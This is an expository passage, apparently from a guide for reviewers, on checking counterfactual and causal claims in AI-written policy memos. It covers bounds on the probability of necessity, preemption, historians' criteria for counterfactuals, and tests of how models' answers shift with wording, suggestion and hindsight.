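General-purpose models have done poorly at the first step. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short computer programs that used a hidden number. The models saw one input and its output, and had to work out what a different input would have produced with the same hidden number. Their accuracy was 25% to 40% lower than when the researchers revealed the number. Some models assumed a value instead of trying to infer it. Models released since then may do better.

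A model's high scores on tests of causal reasoning aren't enough reason to trust its claim that a decision caused an outcome. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) took questions from CLadder, a popular test, and deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what. A proper derivation needs both, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers think the models had probably learned shortcuts from published CLadder questions. Policy questions also seldom come with dependable equations. According to *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six leading models answered open-ended what-if questions best in science and technology, where mechanisms tend to be more stable.

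A reviewer should therefore ask the AI system for its equation and its value of U, and then redo the calculation.

### The probability of necessity

Many claims are about an outcome that either happened or didn't, such as a war or a banking crisis. For these, the reviewer needs the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome that did occur would not have occurred without the suspected cause.

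Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper from 2000, worked out how much data can reveal about this probability. Let p be the share of cases with the policy that had the outcome, and q the share without the policy that had it. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity (PN) lies within these bounds:

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

Suppose 30% of countries with a fixed exchange rate have a crisis within five years, compared with 20% of other countries. If a country had a fixed rate and then a crisis, the probability that the crisis would not have happened without the fixed rate could be anywhere from (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3, or about 33%, to 0.3 / 0.3, or 100%.

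The range is so wide because countries can respond to the policy in four ways, and the data don't show how many respond in each way. The table gives three ways to divide 100 countries among the four responses, all of which fit the data.

| Assumption | Crisis either way | Crisis only with the policy | Crisis only without it | No crisis either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
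| The policy never prevents a crisis | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10/30 = 33% |
| Outcomes with and without it are independent | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 24/30 = 80% |
| The policy prevents as many crises as possible | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30/30 = 100% |

In every row, 30 countries would have a crisis with the policy and 20 would have one without it.

If an AI-written memo gives a single figure here, the reviewer should ask what assumption was added to get it. If the figure is 33%, the memo's author has probably assumed that a fixed exchange rate never prevents a crisis. That is doubtful, since a fixed rate might encourage reckless foreign borrowing in one country and stop runaway inflation in another. If the figure is 80%, the author may have assumed independence. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) calls the assumptions needed for a single figure strong, and recommends a range when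 they aren't credible.

American courts have often held a product responsible for an illness if it more than doubled the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk means that the probability of necessity is at least 50%, but the probability can also be that high when the risk increases by less. The fixed exchange rate raises the risk of a crisis by only half, yet the policy could have been necessary for every crisis that followed it.

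More detailed data can narrow the range. Suppose half of the countries with a fixed rate, and half of those without, have heavy foreign debts.

| | Crisis rate with a fixed exchange rate | Crisis rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily indebted countries | 50% | 10% |
| Other countries | 10% | 30% |
| All countries | 30% | 20% |

For a heavily indebted country that had a fixed rate and a crisis, the lower bound is now (50 − 10) / 50, or 80%. For other countries, the range is 0% to 100%. If the reviewer doesn't know which kind of country it was, the lower bound is 67%, because five-sixths of the crises under fixed rates happened in indebted countries. The earlier figure of 33% is no longer possible, because it relied on the assumption that the policy never prevents a crisis, and according to these figures it does in countries without heavy debts.

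Evidence about how the policy works can lower the upper bound. Suppose a fixed rate affects the risk of a crisis only by raising the chance of a bank run from 20% to 40%, and a run raises the chance of a crisis from 10% to 60%. The overall crisis rates are still 30% with the fixed rate and 20% without it, and the lower bound is still one third. But some crises happen without a run, and the upper bound falls to about 87%, provided that nothing else influences both runs and crises. Even partial knowledge of the causal paths can help, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

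Tian and Pearl's bounds compare a policy with only one alternative, but a ministry may have had several alternatives. Shu and Li's *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves the tightest possible bounds for any number of options and outcomes. An analyst could use them, for example, to bound the probability that a rival would have obtained a part under free trade but not under licensing or a ban.

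If there may be confounding, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0% to 100% given only records of what governments chose. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how adding a randomised trial can help. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Outside the trial, patients chose for themselves, and equal numbers took and avoided the drug. Of those who took it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it.

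Even if the drug barely raises the death rate, as the manufacturer argues, it can still have caused every death among the patients who chose it. Of 2,000 patients, 1,000 chose the drug and 1,000 avoided it. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Among those who avoided it, 28 did die, so none of those who chose it would have died without it. Two of them did die, so the drug must have killed both, and the probability of necessity is 100%. An analyst who had only the trial and assumed that the drug never saves a life would have put this probability at 12.5%.

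Policy analysts rarely have both kinds of data, but a policy's average effect can be just as misleading about the governments that chose it.

### When a backup cause was waiting

Balke and Pearl describe a firing squad in which Bob and the other riflemen shoot if the captain gives the signal. Bob fires and the prisoner dies. Since Bob fired, the captain must have given the signal, so the others would have killed the prisoner even if Bob had not fired. Bob's shot therefore made no difference under the "but for" test, which checks whether the outcome would have happened without the action.

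A policy can have a backup too. Suppose an export ban stopped a shipment of parts to a rival, but customs officers in an allied port would have seized the parts if the exporter had sent them. The rival would not have received the parts even without the ban. Most people would still say that the ban stopped the shipment, since the customs officers never had to act. Philosophers call cases like this preemption.

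The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of "cause" that fits this judgement. As *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains, it applies the "but for" test while keeping some other facts as they were. The customs officers seized nothing. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the ban, the parts reach the rival, so the ban counts as a cause.

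Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The ban kept the parts from the rival, but the country could have managed without it as long as the port's officers were reliable. A memo that recommends renewing the ban needs to address whether the country could manage without it, and evidence that the ban stopped a shipment isn't enough.

Sometimes either of two policies would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose two countries make the parts jointly, any sale needs both governments' approval, and both ban exports. The rival gets the parts only if both bans are lifted. On Halpern's definition, the two bans together are a cause, although neither is one by itself. The reviewer should therefore test the bans together, as with claims that could each support the same advice.

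Language models may answer a different question from the one the reviewer has in mind. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case in which A poisons a victim's coffee before B, who intends to do the same, can act. A model named A's poisoning as the actual cause of death, as most people would. That answer leaves open whether the victim would have survived if A had done nothing. It is safer to ask an AI system separately what produced the outcome and what would have happened without the decision.

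No definition of causation handles every case well. Dawid and Musio say that the "but for" test can't deal with many legal disputes that involve competing causes, and that Halpern admits he has not found a fully satisfying definition. A low probability of necessity may mean only that a backup cause would have produced the same outcome, so a memo's author shouldn't use it to argue that a policy played no part.

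### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that claims about what would have happened in a single case go beyond any possible data. We never see both outcomes for the same country, so we can't learn from any amount of data how the two are related. Analysts can still get a single answer, but Dawid objected in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that such quantities "only become identifiable because you've invented something". The two tax equations illustrate his point because they fit exactly the same data but give different answers.

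Pearl's side replies that U stands for real but unrecorded facts, which in medicine might include a patient's physiology and history. If we knew them all, we could work out what would have happened. Dawid objects that this assumes the outcome was fully determined in advance, which he considers an odd basis for a general theory of causes.

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't invent hidden facts to make every outcome predictable, but thinks counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities. If a model includes every real cause and the rest is chance, knowing whether a country had a crisis with the policy doesn't help predict whether it would have had one without it. This is the independence assumption in the table, which gives 80%. But few models of a national economy include every real cause.

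A reviewer can make this dispute practical by asking what U stands for. In the tax example, U was 1, meaning something other than the tax added a point to unemployment. If the author says that a car plant closed that spring for unrelated reasons, the reviewer can check when it closed and how many people lost their jobs. If the author can't name anything, the claim that unemployment would have risen by 2 points anyway depends entirely on the equation.

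Even a well-supported value of U may not last. Tian and Pearl note that a patient's hidden characteristics may stay much the same, whereas economic conditions can change quickly. Last year's value is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the government cut the tax now.

Bounds offer a partial answer to Dawid's objection, and he uses them himself. He and Musio call the range an "interval of ambiguity". It shows how far a claim goes beyond the data. More records of the same kind would not narrow it. Even with data on a million countries, we could say only that the probability of necessity in the exchange-rate example lies between 33% and 100%. The range also holds whether the outcome depended on hidden facts or on chance.

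The bounds still hold only if the country is similar to the countries the percentages came from and the percentages are accurate. With only 40 countries in each group, the 10-point difference in crisis rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. The true difference could then be zero, and the author could not even claim that the probability was at least one third.

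## Choosing the standard a claim must meet

A claim can do well on the historians' tests and badly on the formal ones, or the reverse. The reviewer should therefore decide which tests apply before seeing the results, so that the memo's author can't pick whichever set favors the claim.

The two traditions ask similar questions. The table pairs each of the six historical criteria with its nearest formal counterpart.

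| Historians' criterion | Formal counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An intervention that sets one variable to one stated value | Formal methods have no answer for "some other policy". |
| Minimal rewrite | Changing that variable and leaving its past alone | Historians also ask how the change could have come about. |
| Cotenability | Keeping the model's other equations and the facts of the case | A model shows which facts the analyst has to recalculate. |
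| Theoretical consistency | The equations themselves | An equation has to give the size of an effect. |
| Statistical consistency | The data, compared under a research design | Formal methods also ask why some cases had the policy. |
| Projectability | Correct predictions outside the sample | Historians also accept other evidence, such as a new archive. |

### Saying exactly what changes

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, imagines diners who wish their taxi driver had taken them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant A, 10% to B and 10% to C, but these figures don't establish where they would go if told to avoid A. It seems natural to assume that they would be equally likely to choose B or C. However, if C pays a tenth of the drivers to take everyone there and the other drivers never go to C, those others would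 all go to B, so the chance of ending up at B would be 90%.

"If Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated" is vague in the same way. Levy lists four versions: Princip missed, he missed the archduke but killed his wife, he never fired, or nobody attempted an assassination. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each. Similarly, a memo that says "if the ministry had chosen some other system" has to name the system or give a probability for each possibility.

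### Leaving the past alone

Pearl calls the formal version of a minimal rewrite "mini-surgery" and writes it as do(X = x). The analyst deletes the equation that normally determines X, sets X to x and recalculates whatever depends on X. This differs from looking up cases in which X happened to equal x.

Suppose half of all countries have weak industry, and exporting states ban sales to 80% of those countries and 20% of the others. Under a ban, 20% of weapons programmes in countries with weak industry finish within ten years, compared with 60% elsewhere. Among the countries that faced a ban, the share that finish is

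0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%.

If someone imposed a ban on a country chosen at random, the chance would be

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%.

The figure is 28% if we treat a ban as evidence that the country's industry was already weak, and 40% if we leave our estimate of its industry unchanged. The general formula for the second calculation is P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), where the sum runs over the possible earlier circumstances z.

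Pearl connects this operation with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one moment determine everything else. A minister who voted for the ban could then have voted against it, with exactly the same past, only if something had broken those laws. In the imagined world Lewis considers closest to ours, history is the same until shortly before the vote, when a "small miracle", perhaps a few nerve cells firing differently, changes the minister's mind. The normal laws apply from then on. Lewis would accept a small miracle to keep a long stretch of history the same, but not a large and widespread one.

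People don't always hold the past fixed. In an example that Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this second kind of reasoning "back-tracking". He thinks it can be right in some conversations, but that we normally hold the quarrel fixed and conclude that Jack would refuse.

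A memo might back-track like this: "If the cabinet had rejected the ban, relations would have to have been better, so the rival would have accepted inspections." The author credits the absence of a ban with the benefits of friendlier relations. Lewis notes that phrases like "would have to have been" are typical of back-tracking, so reviewers can search for them.

Lewis allows a short transition period before the change, in which events already differ from what actually happened. If a match lying a foot from the box had been struck at noon, for example, it would have had to cross that foot before noon. Pearl's operation has no such period, but historians who ask how a change could have come about are mostly asking about the transition.

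Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's theory often fails to explain why the future depends on the present but the past does not, because it gives the wrong results for irreversible physical processes. A policy analyst can avoid this problem by stating that the past stays fixed.

### Deciding what else stays the same

If Julius Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Lewis says either answer is acceptable, but not both together. The answer depends on whether we hold fixed the weapons of the 1950s or Caesar's own knowledge of war.

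A structural model leaves less room for choice, because the analyst can keep only the facts that the change would not have affected. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have avoided war even without nuclear weapons. He went through postwar history as it happened, including the Cuban missile crisis. Lebow objects that Khrushchev would have had no reason to send conventionally armed missiles to Cuba, because they could not have deterred an American invasion. If Mueller had used a model in which the crisis depended on nuclear weapons, he would have had to work out whether the crisis would still have happened. But a model doesn't help if its author left out that dependence.

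### How could it have happened?

Levy asks whether the United States would have entered the First World War without Germany's submarine campaign. To imagine the war without the campaign, a historian has to consider German politics, perceptions and willingness to take risks. A German government cautious enough to hold back its submarines might have fought the rest of the war differently too. The formal operation sets submarine attacks to zero and leaves all of this out.

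That is sometimes an advantage. A court assessing discrimination can evaluate another of Pearl's examples, "She would have been hired had she not been a female," without a story about how the applicant could have been born male. But a reviewer asking whether a government made a mistake needs to know whether it could have acted differently.

The two traditions also disagree about comparable cases. Levy mentions that analysts of American football can give each team's chance of winning at any point in a game because they have records of many similar games, but there was only one Cuban missile crisis. Levy says the absence of comparable cases is an argument for using counterfactuals. If reviewers always demanded such cases, they would reject counterfactuals when analysts have little else to rely on.

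Comparable cases may exist for part of a claim. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts. Politics affects whether anyone tries to kill a leader, but luck largely determines whether the attempt succeeds. Levy reports that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and institutional change, while failed ones did not. This is good evidence that individual leaders matter, but it can't show what would have happened in 1914 if Princip had missed.

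### When the other side expected the decision

Changing one decision on its own in a counterfactual is harder when other people had planned for that decision. Tetlock and Belkin's book has two chapters on counterfactuals and game theory, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Barry Weingast. A game-theoretic model lists each side's options, how the others would respond, and what everyone would gain or lose. The choices are in equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own. Expectations about moves that nobody makes help explain these choices. For example, if a government never attacks because it expects retaliation, that retaliation won't appear in any record.

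Citing both chapters, Levy says that a choice outside the equilibrium is not a minimal rewrite, because the person would have had to act against their own interests as they saw them. But some games have several equilibria. Suppose two allies benefit from having the same export rules, whatever those rules are. Both have bans, but both could have had licences, and in either case neither would want to switch alone. "If both had used licences" is therefore a reasonable antecedent, while "if only one had used licences" needs a further explanation.

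Expecting a decision can also change what happens before it. In the invented memo, the rival opened its own parts factory 14 months after the export ban, so it may have started building before the ban. Suppose the factory cost $400 million and would save the rival $1 billion if there was a ban, but nothing otherwise. It was then worth building if the chance of a ban was above 40%. Suppose also that the rival put the chance at 50% in 2018 and so started work that year.

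If one minister had unexpectedly changed sides in March 2019, the rival would already have spent the $400 million. But if the cabinet had been known for years to oppose bans, the rival might have put the chance of a ban at 10% and spent the money on its prototype instead. Suppose the prototype would have been ready at the end of 2023 in the first case and at the end of 2022 in the second. It was actually ready at the end of 2025, so the vote delayed it by two years, and the cabinet's known willingness to impose a ban delayed it by three.

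A structural model can include beliefs, but its author then has to say whether anyone expected the imagined change. Levy objects that German leaders would have seen Lebow's peaceful 1917 coming. This objection is also about expectations, so a model that changed only the situation in 1917 would not account for it.

### False precision and weak tests

Critics say that formal models give guesses about unique events a false precision. Bueno de Mesquita, who builds models to forecast political decisions, admits in *Predicting Policy Choices* that a model of real bargaining needs "some arbitrary heuristic rules" to predict when the bargaining will end. Another analyst could choose different rules and get a different answer from the same facts. A memo claiming a 62% chance that tougher sanctions would have forced a deal might not mention that the figure depends on such rules.

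*Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) argues that game theory combined with data can help analysts estimate how likely different outcomes are and compare tactics. But a model's good forecasting record is only indirect evidence that its counterfactuals are correct.

The main argument against the historians' criteria is that they reject too few false claims. Levy observes that scholars who emphasise chance and scholars who emphasise deeper causes often reach opposite conclusions about the same case. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the tests reject 30% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Of 100 claims, 45 true and 35 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has only a 56% chance of being true. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real rates without knowing which claims are true. AI systems probably make the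 problem worse, because a model with access to the criteria can easily generate details that satisfy them, such as an undecided minister, an exact date and a respected theory.

The greater danger is false precision when nobody can test the equations on other cases, and weak tests when nobody checked a claim against data that could have shown it was wrong.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies* describes how Weingast did this for the American Civil War. He attributed the country's earlier stability to a "balance rule", under which free and slave states joined the Union in pairs and each side could veto national policy. The rule collapsed in the 1850s. Weingast used game theory to estimate what would have happened if people had chosen differently. His main claim is about a unique institution, so nobody can test it directly, but other implications of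 his approach are testable.

### Passing one standard and failing the other

Suppose a finance minister's casting vote raised a region's payroll tax, and unemployment then rose by two points. A memo claims that unemployment would not have risen if the minister had voted the other way. The claim is clear and changes only one vote. Economists accept that taxing jobs can reduce hiring, unemployment rose by two points in other regions that raised the tax, and employers blamed the tax in letters at the time. The claim therefore does well on the historians' six criteria. But it fails the formal test if, as in the earlier tax example, a comparison with similar regions that did not raise the tax shows that the tax accounts for only about half a point of the increase. The formal result should take priority here because good comparison cases exist.

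The Black Death is an example of the opposite. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many lives in fourteenth-century Europe. A simple epidemic model supports them. If each infected person infects two others, ten cases lead to 10,240 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If travel restrictions cut the number from two to 0.8, ten cases lead to about one. (These rates are invented.)

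Lebow rejects the historians' claim because the antecedent is unrealistic. People would have had to know that they could affect the spread of disease, and towns would have needed the power to restrict trade over merchants' objections. He says that large-scale quarantines against plague did not begin until the eighteenth century. The model can still show how restrictions would affect an epidemic, but not that medieval rulers made a mistake.

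### Assigning the standard

The reviewer should choose the standard based on what the claim says and what evidence could exist, so that an author who ignored good data does not get an easier test. The reviewer answers the questions below in order and stops at the first "yes".

1. Does the claim use a past case to predict what a policy will do? It is a forward-looking analogy.
2. Is it about the average effect of something that many places or people experienced? It is a claim about a repeated policy with data.
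3. Is it about one decision, and does a model exist that has worked in other cases and allows for how people would have reacted? It is a claim about a single decision with a usable model.
4. Does the outcome depend on how rivals or allies would have responded to each other? It is a claim about a unique strategic event.

If every answer is "no", the claim should meet the same standard as a unique strategic event, without the requirement about expectations.

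| Type of claim | Standard it must meet | Strongest wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated policy with data | A stated baseline, similar cases without the policy, and a research design whose assumptions hold up | "On average", with a range and the main assumption | On average, the tax added about half a point to unemployment in the regions that raised it, if other regions show what would have happened there. |
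| Single decision with a usable model | Tested equations, evidence about the special circumstances of the case, and a realistic alternative decision | "Probably", with a range and the name of the model | According to this model, the tax probably caused about one point of this region's three-point rise. |
| Unique strategic event | The historians' tests for the claim and its opposite, an account of what each side expected, and other evidence for at least one implication | "May well have", with the main objection and no exact figure | Europe may well have avoided war in 1914 if Franz Ferdinand had survived, but Germany might have started one later. |
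| Forward-looking analogy | A past claim that meets its own standard, evidence that the important conditions still hold, and a dated forecast | "Suggests", with a probability | The earlier ban slowed a similar programme, which suggests a 60% chance that a new one would delay this prototype beyond 2030. |

The examples show only the wording, and each still needs the evidence in the second column.

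A usable model can be as simple as a rule and a set of records. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, the agency asked a team of experts how it might have caught him earlier. Lebow says the experts imagined various procedures and asked which would have exposed him. Suppose one was an automatic check on large cash deposits. Ames's bank records would show when the check would have flagged him. It would be harder to say whether anyone would have acted on the warning, or whether Ames would have hidden the money if he had known about the check.

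For unique events, Lebow agrees with the political scientist Steven Weber that counterfactuals work better as "learning devices" than as data. They can draw attention to options and risks that an official overlooked. A recommendation that needs more certainty than "may well have" conveys should have other support.

An analogy depends on both a claim about the past and a claim that the present is similar, so their probabilities multiply. If there is a 60% chance that firmness would have stopped Hitler in 1938 and, if so, a 50% chance that the same reasoning applies to a dictator today, the chance that the analogy holds is 30%.

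The claim that the export ban delayed the prototype by two years is about a single rival that could anticipate the ban and adapt to it. Without a tested model, the memo's author could say at most that the ban may well have delayed the prototype. The author could defend a figure if the rival's production records showed that work had stopped because one imported part was unavailable, and engineers could estimate from similar projects how long the remaining work would have taken.

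## Testing for intuition, suggestion and hindsight in the model's answer

A model can get a counterfactual question wrong without any intent to mislead, by giving the answer that sounds right, following a hint in the question, or judging a past decision by facts that emerged later. The memo seldom shows which error occurred. But a model, unlike a human adviser, can answer a question many times without remembering its earlier answers. The reviewer can therefore change one detail that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer changes.

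### Forty policies and five ways of asking

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about real policies. Some findings are what most people would expect, such as that a tobacco control programme in California reduced smoking. Others are surprising. When daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness increased, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price and no longer felt obliged to be on time.

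For 14 policies, the models answered yes or no to a claim, for example that a minimum wage rise had reduced employment. For the other 26, they chose whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Each model answered every question ten times in each of five wordings, for a total of 8,000 trials across the models.

| Wording | Correct, all 40 policies | Correct, the 26 with three options |
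|---|---|---|
| Asks for causes, confounders and a prediction under set headings | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| Asks the model to think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| Tells the model that it is an experienced econometrician | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| Adds that some analysts think the policy had no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% |

On average, the models answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, ranging from 67.6% for GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for GPT-5.2. That average overstates their ability, because the correct answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have got them all right. The models scored 98.7% on those questions and 69.3% on the other 26.

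The false consensus lowered accuracy the most, to about chance on the 26 harder questions. Confusing wording may explain some of the drop, since the prompt asked whether the outcome would have been "essentially the same" and then required one of the three options. The expert role also lowered accuracy. Of the wrong answers models gave in that role, 65% were "no significant change", and He suspects that the role makes models hedge too much.

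### Intuition or a misread question?

The paper's explanation is that models start from an intuitive answer and reasoning only partly corrects it. On the 26 harder questions, asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings but only 13.8 for counter-intuitive ones.

Intuition doesn't seem to be the main problem, though, because the models did no better on the obvious findings than on the counter-intuitive ones. Across all five wordings, they got 68.2% of the obvious findings right and 69.0% of the counter-intuitive ones. Only eight counter-intuitive policies had three options, and the models did very badly on two of them, the daycare fines (39%) and laws that let people carry concealed guns (38%). They averaged about 79% on the other six, well above their score on the obvious findings.

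The labels are also not very reliable. Three annotators from economics, statistics and medicine predicted 63% to 65% of the findings correctly, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because about two-thirds of the remaining variation was between policies. But the calculation had already accounted for intuitiveness, so that variation must come from other differences between the policies.

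Many of the errors were reversals. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Intuition could have caused these reversals, but so could losing track of the question, which was about a world without the policy. For example, a model trained on evidence that the tobacco programme reduced smoking might answer "decrease", giving the programme's effect instead of the effect of its absence. Intuition can't explain that mistake, because the intuitive answer, "increase", was correct. Careful step-by-step reasoning would mostly prevent it, which fits the jump to 93%.

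The question also lacked a baseline. Smoking was already falling across the United States, so without the programme it would probably have kept falling in California, but more slowly. "Decrease" is a fair answer if the baseline is earlier years, but the answer key is based on a comparison with what actually happened.

With the daycare fines, intuition and misreading lead to the same wrong answer. A second question would have separated them.

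| What the model does | "What did the fines do to lateness?" | "Without the fines, would lateness have been higher or lower than it was?" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the finding and reads both questions correctly | Raised it | Lower |
| Assumes that fines deter people | Reduced it | Higher |
| Knows the finding but misreads the second question | Raised it | Higher |

The difference matters to a reviewer because clearer wording fixes a misread question but not a mistaken belief.

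### Less famous findings and newer models

The trials date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.2 already made few of these errors, but the test used only prominent studies that the models had probably seen in training. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) drew 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. It described a study's setting and asked models whether the study had found a positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant effect. GPT-5.2 answered about 73% correctly, and the best of 19 models about 84%.

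When a study found no significant effect, the models predicted this only 19% of the time. Some of these misses are defensible, since a real effect can be too small for a study to detect. But a model that rarely predicts "no effect" will rarely conclude that things would have turned out the same without a policy, which is often the opposing claim a reviewer needs to test.

Lee and colleagues also measured suggestion by giving the models the result of a related study from another setting before asking about the target study. When the two studies had different results, accuracy averaged 44%, about 11.5 points lower than when the models saw no related study. When the related result was replaced with a false one, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 66%, while that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on this task, fell only from 91% to 88%. A ministry that mentions an earlier ban that "worked" could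 sway a model in the same way.

On open-ended questions, models sometimes stop applying the imagined change. *The Illusion of What If* scored answers to 220 what-if questions, and the best model, GPT-5.5, got 64.6 out of 100. The judge was GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, which may have raised GPT-5.5's score. One recurring fault was "premise drift", in which an answer returns to real-world assumptions. For example, an account of a world without the export ban might include the parts factory that the rival built because of the ban.

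### Asking in pairs

These results suggest checks a reviewer can run on the claim that, without the export ban, the rival would have had its prototype by the end of 2023. The reviewer should put each question to the same model in a fresh session without the memo, because otherwise the model may just produce arguments for what it wrote. All the figures below are invented.

An auditor can **reverse the hypothesis** by asking one session for the probability that the prototype would have been ready by then, and another for the probability that it would not. If the answers are 70% and 50%, they add up to 120% instead of 100%, so the model leans towards whichever statement it is asked about. If a and b are the two answers, the lean is (a + b − 1) / 2, here 10 points. The corrected estimate for the first question is (a + 1 − b) / 2, or 60%, assuming that the lean is equally strong in both directions.

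An auditor can ask the model about both the policy and its absence. The questions "How did the ban affect the completion date?" and "Without the ban, would the prototype have been ready earlier or later than it was?" should get opposite answers. The words "than it was" state the baseline, which the test on 40 policies left out.

**A reviewer can swap the actors' names.** If the memo is about an American ban on sales to China, the reviewer can rewrite the same facts with China imposing the ban on the United States. A third version can use "Country A" and "Country B". If the estimated delay from the ban shrinks from two years to six months after the swap, that doesn't prove prejudice, because names carry real information, such as how large a country's chip industry is. But the model should be able to identify the fact that explains the difference, which the reviewer can then check.

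**Inserting and removing a consensus.** The auditor asks the question with no mention of other people's views, then with "most analysts think the ban had no effect", then with "most analysts think the ban worked". The last version is needed because He inserted only the claim of no effect, which can't distinguish deference from a general drift towards cautious answers. If the estimates are 70%, 45% and 80%, the two claims of consensus produce answers 35 points apart. A real consensus is some evidence, but an assertion with no names or reasons shouldn't make that much difference.

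If it does, the reviewer should ask for the prompt that produced the memo. An official who typed "explain why the ban worked" gave the model a suggestion at least as strong as the one in the test. (Beliefs given to an agent before it analyses data can do similar harm.)

Running the same prompt repeatedly is no substitute for changing its wording. In the tests on 40 policies, a majority vote raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive questions only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept giving the same wrong answers. If each run had an independent 69% chance of being right, the majority of ten runs would be right about 89% of the time. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how much answers vary by chance, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake that variation for the effect of a new wording.

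A model can also pass all these checks and still be wrong. If its answers rest on a firm assumption that fines deter people, they will be consistent across both daycare questions, and only the evidence from Israel can correct them.

### Two questions about a past decision

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 using accounts of obscure events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told several groups different endings to the war and gave another group no ending. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely than the group with no ending did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

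Calling a past decision a mistake in a memo can mean either that the decision was unreasonable or that another choice would have turned out better. Whether the decision was reasonable depends only on what the decision-makers could have known at the time. Judging how another choice would have turned out requires all the evidence, however late it appeared. For example, the Soviet sources that changed historians' view of Khrushchev came out decades after the missile crisis. In the first of Pearl's three steps, the analyst must also use the actual outcome to infer the circumstances of the case.

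Suppose that in March 2019 the cabinet's advisers estimated a 70% chance that the rival could not make its own parts. The ban would cost exporters $300 million. It would be worth $1 billion to the country if the rival could not make the parts, and nothing if it could. The expected benefit of $700 million exceeded the cost, so the ban was a reasonable choice. The rival then made its own parts without difficulty, so the country would have been $300 million better off without the ban. An AI system that confuses whether a decision was reasonable with whether it turned out well will blame the cabinet for bad luck, or praise a reckless decision that happened to work.

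Some signs of hindsight are visible in the text. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting passages in news articles that could bias readers, lists phrases such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known", and the habit of citing early warnings while leaving out the doubts of the time. A fair account would mention that analysts were divided and what each side relied on. But a model can avoid these phrases and still use what it knows about later events. Ferguson's rule about options that people considered at the time doesn't prevent this either, because an author can take an option from the cabinet papers and give it a probability that only makes sense in hindsight.

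### Later facts in old search results

An AI system judging whether the 2019 decision was reasonable should use only what was knowable in March 2019. Hindsight leakage occurs when later information enters the analysis. Restricting web searches to pages from before the decision is a poor safeguard against it.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages from before the opening dates of 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The rates were higher for DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55%. A language model judged the pages, and its scores exactly matched human scores for about three-quarters of a sample.

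The later facts got in through several routes:

- A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter for 2021, although its owners had added launches up to 2023.
- An article from 2016 was clean, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

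Results for older dates contained later information more often, since the pages had had more time to change. About 46% of the Google results for 2021 did, compared with 27% for 2025.

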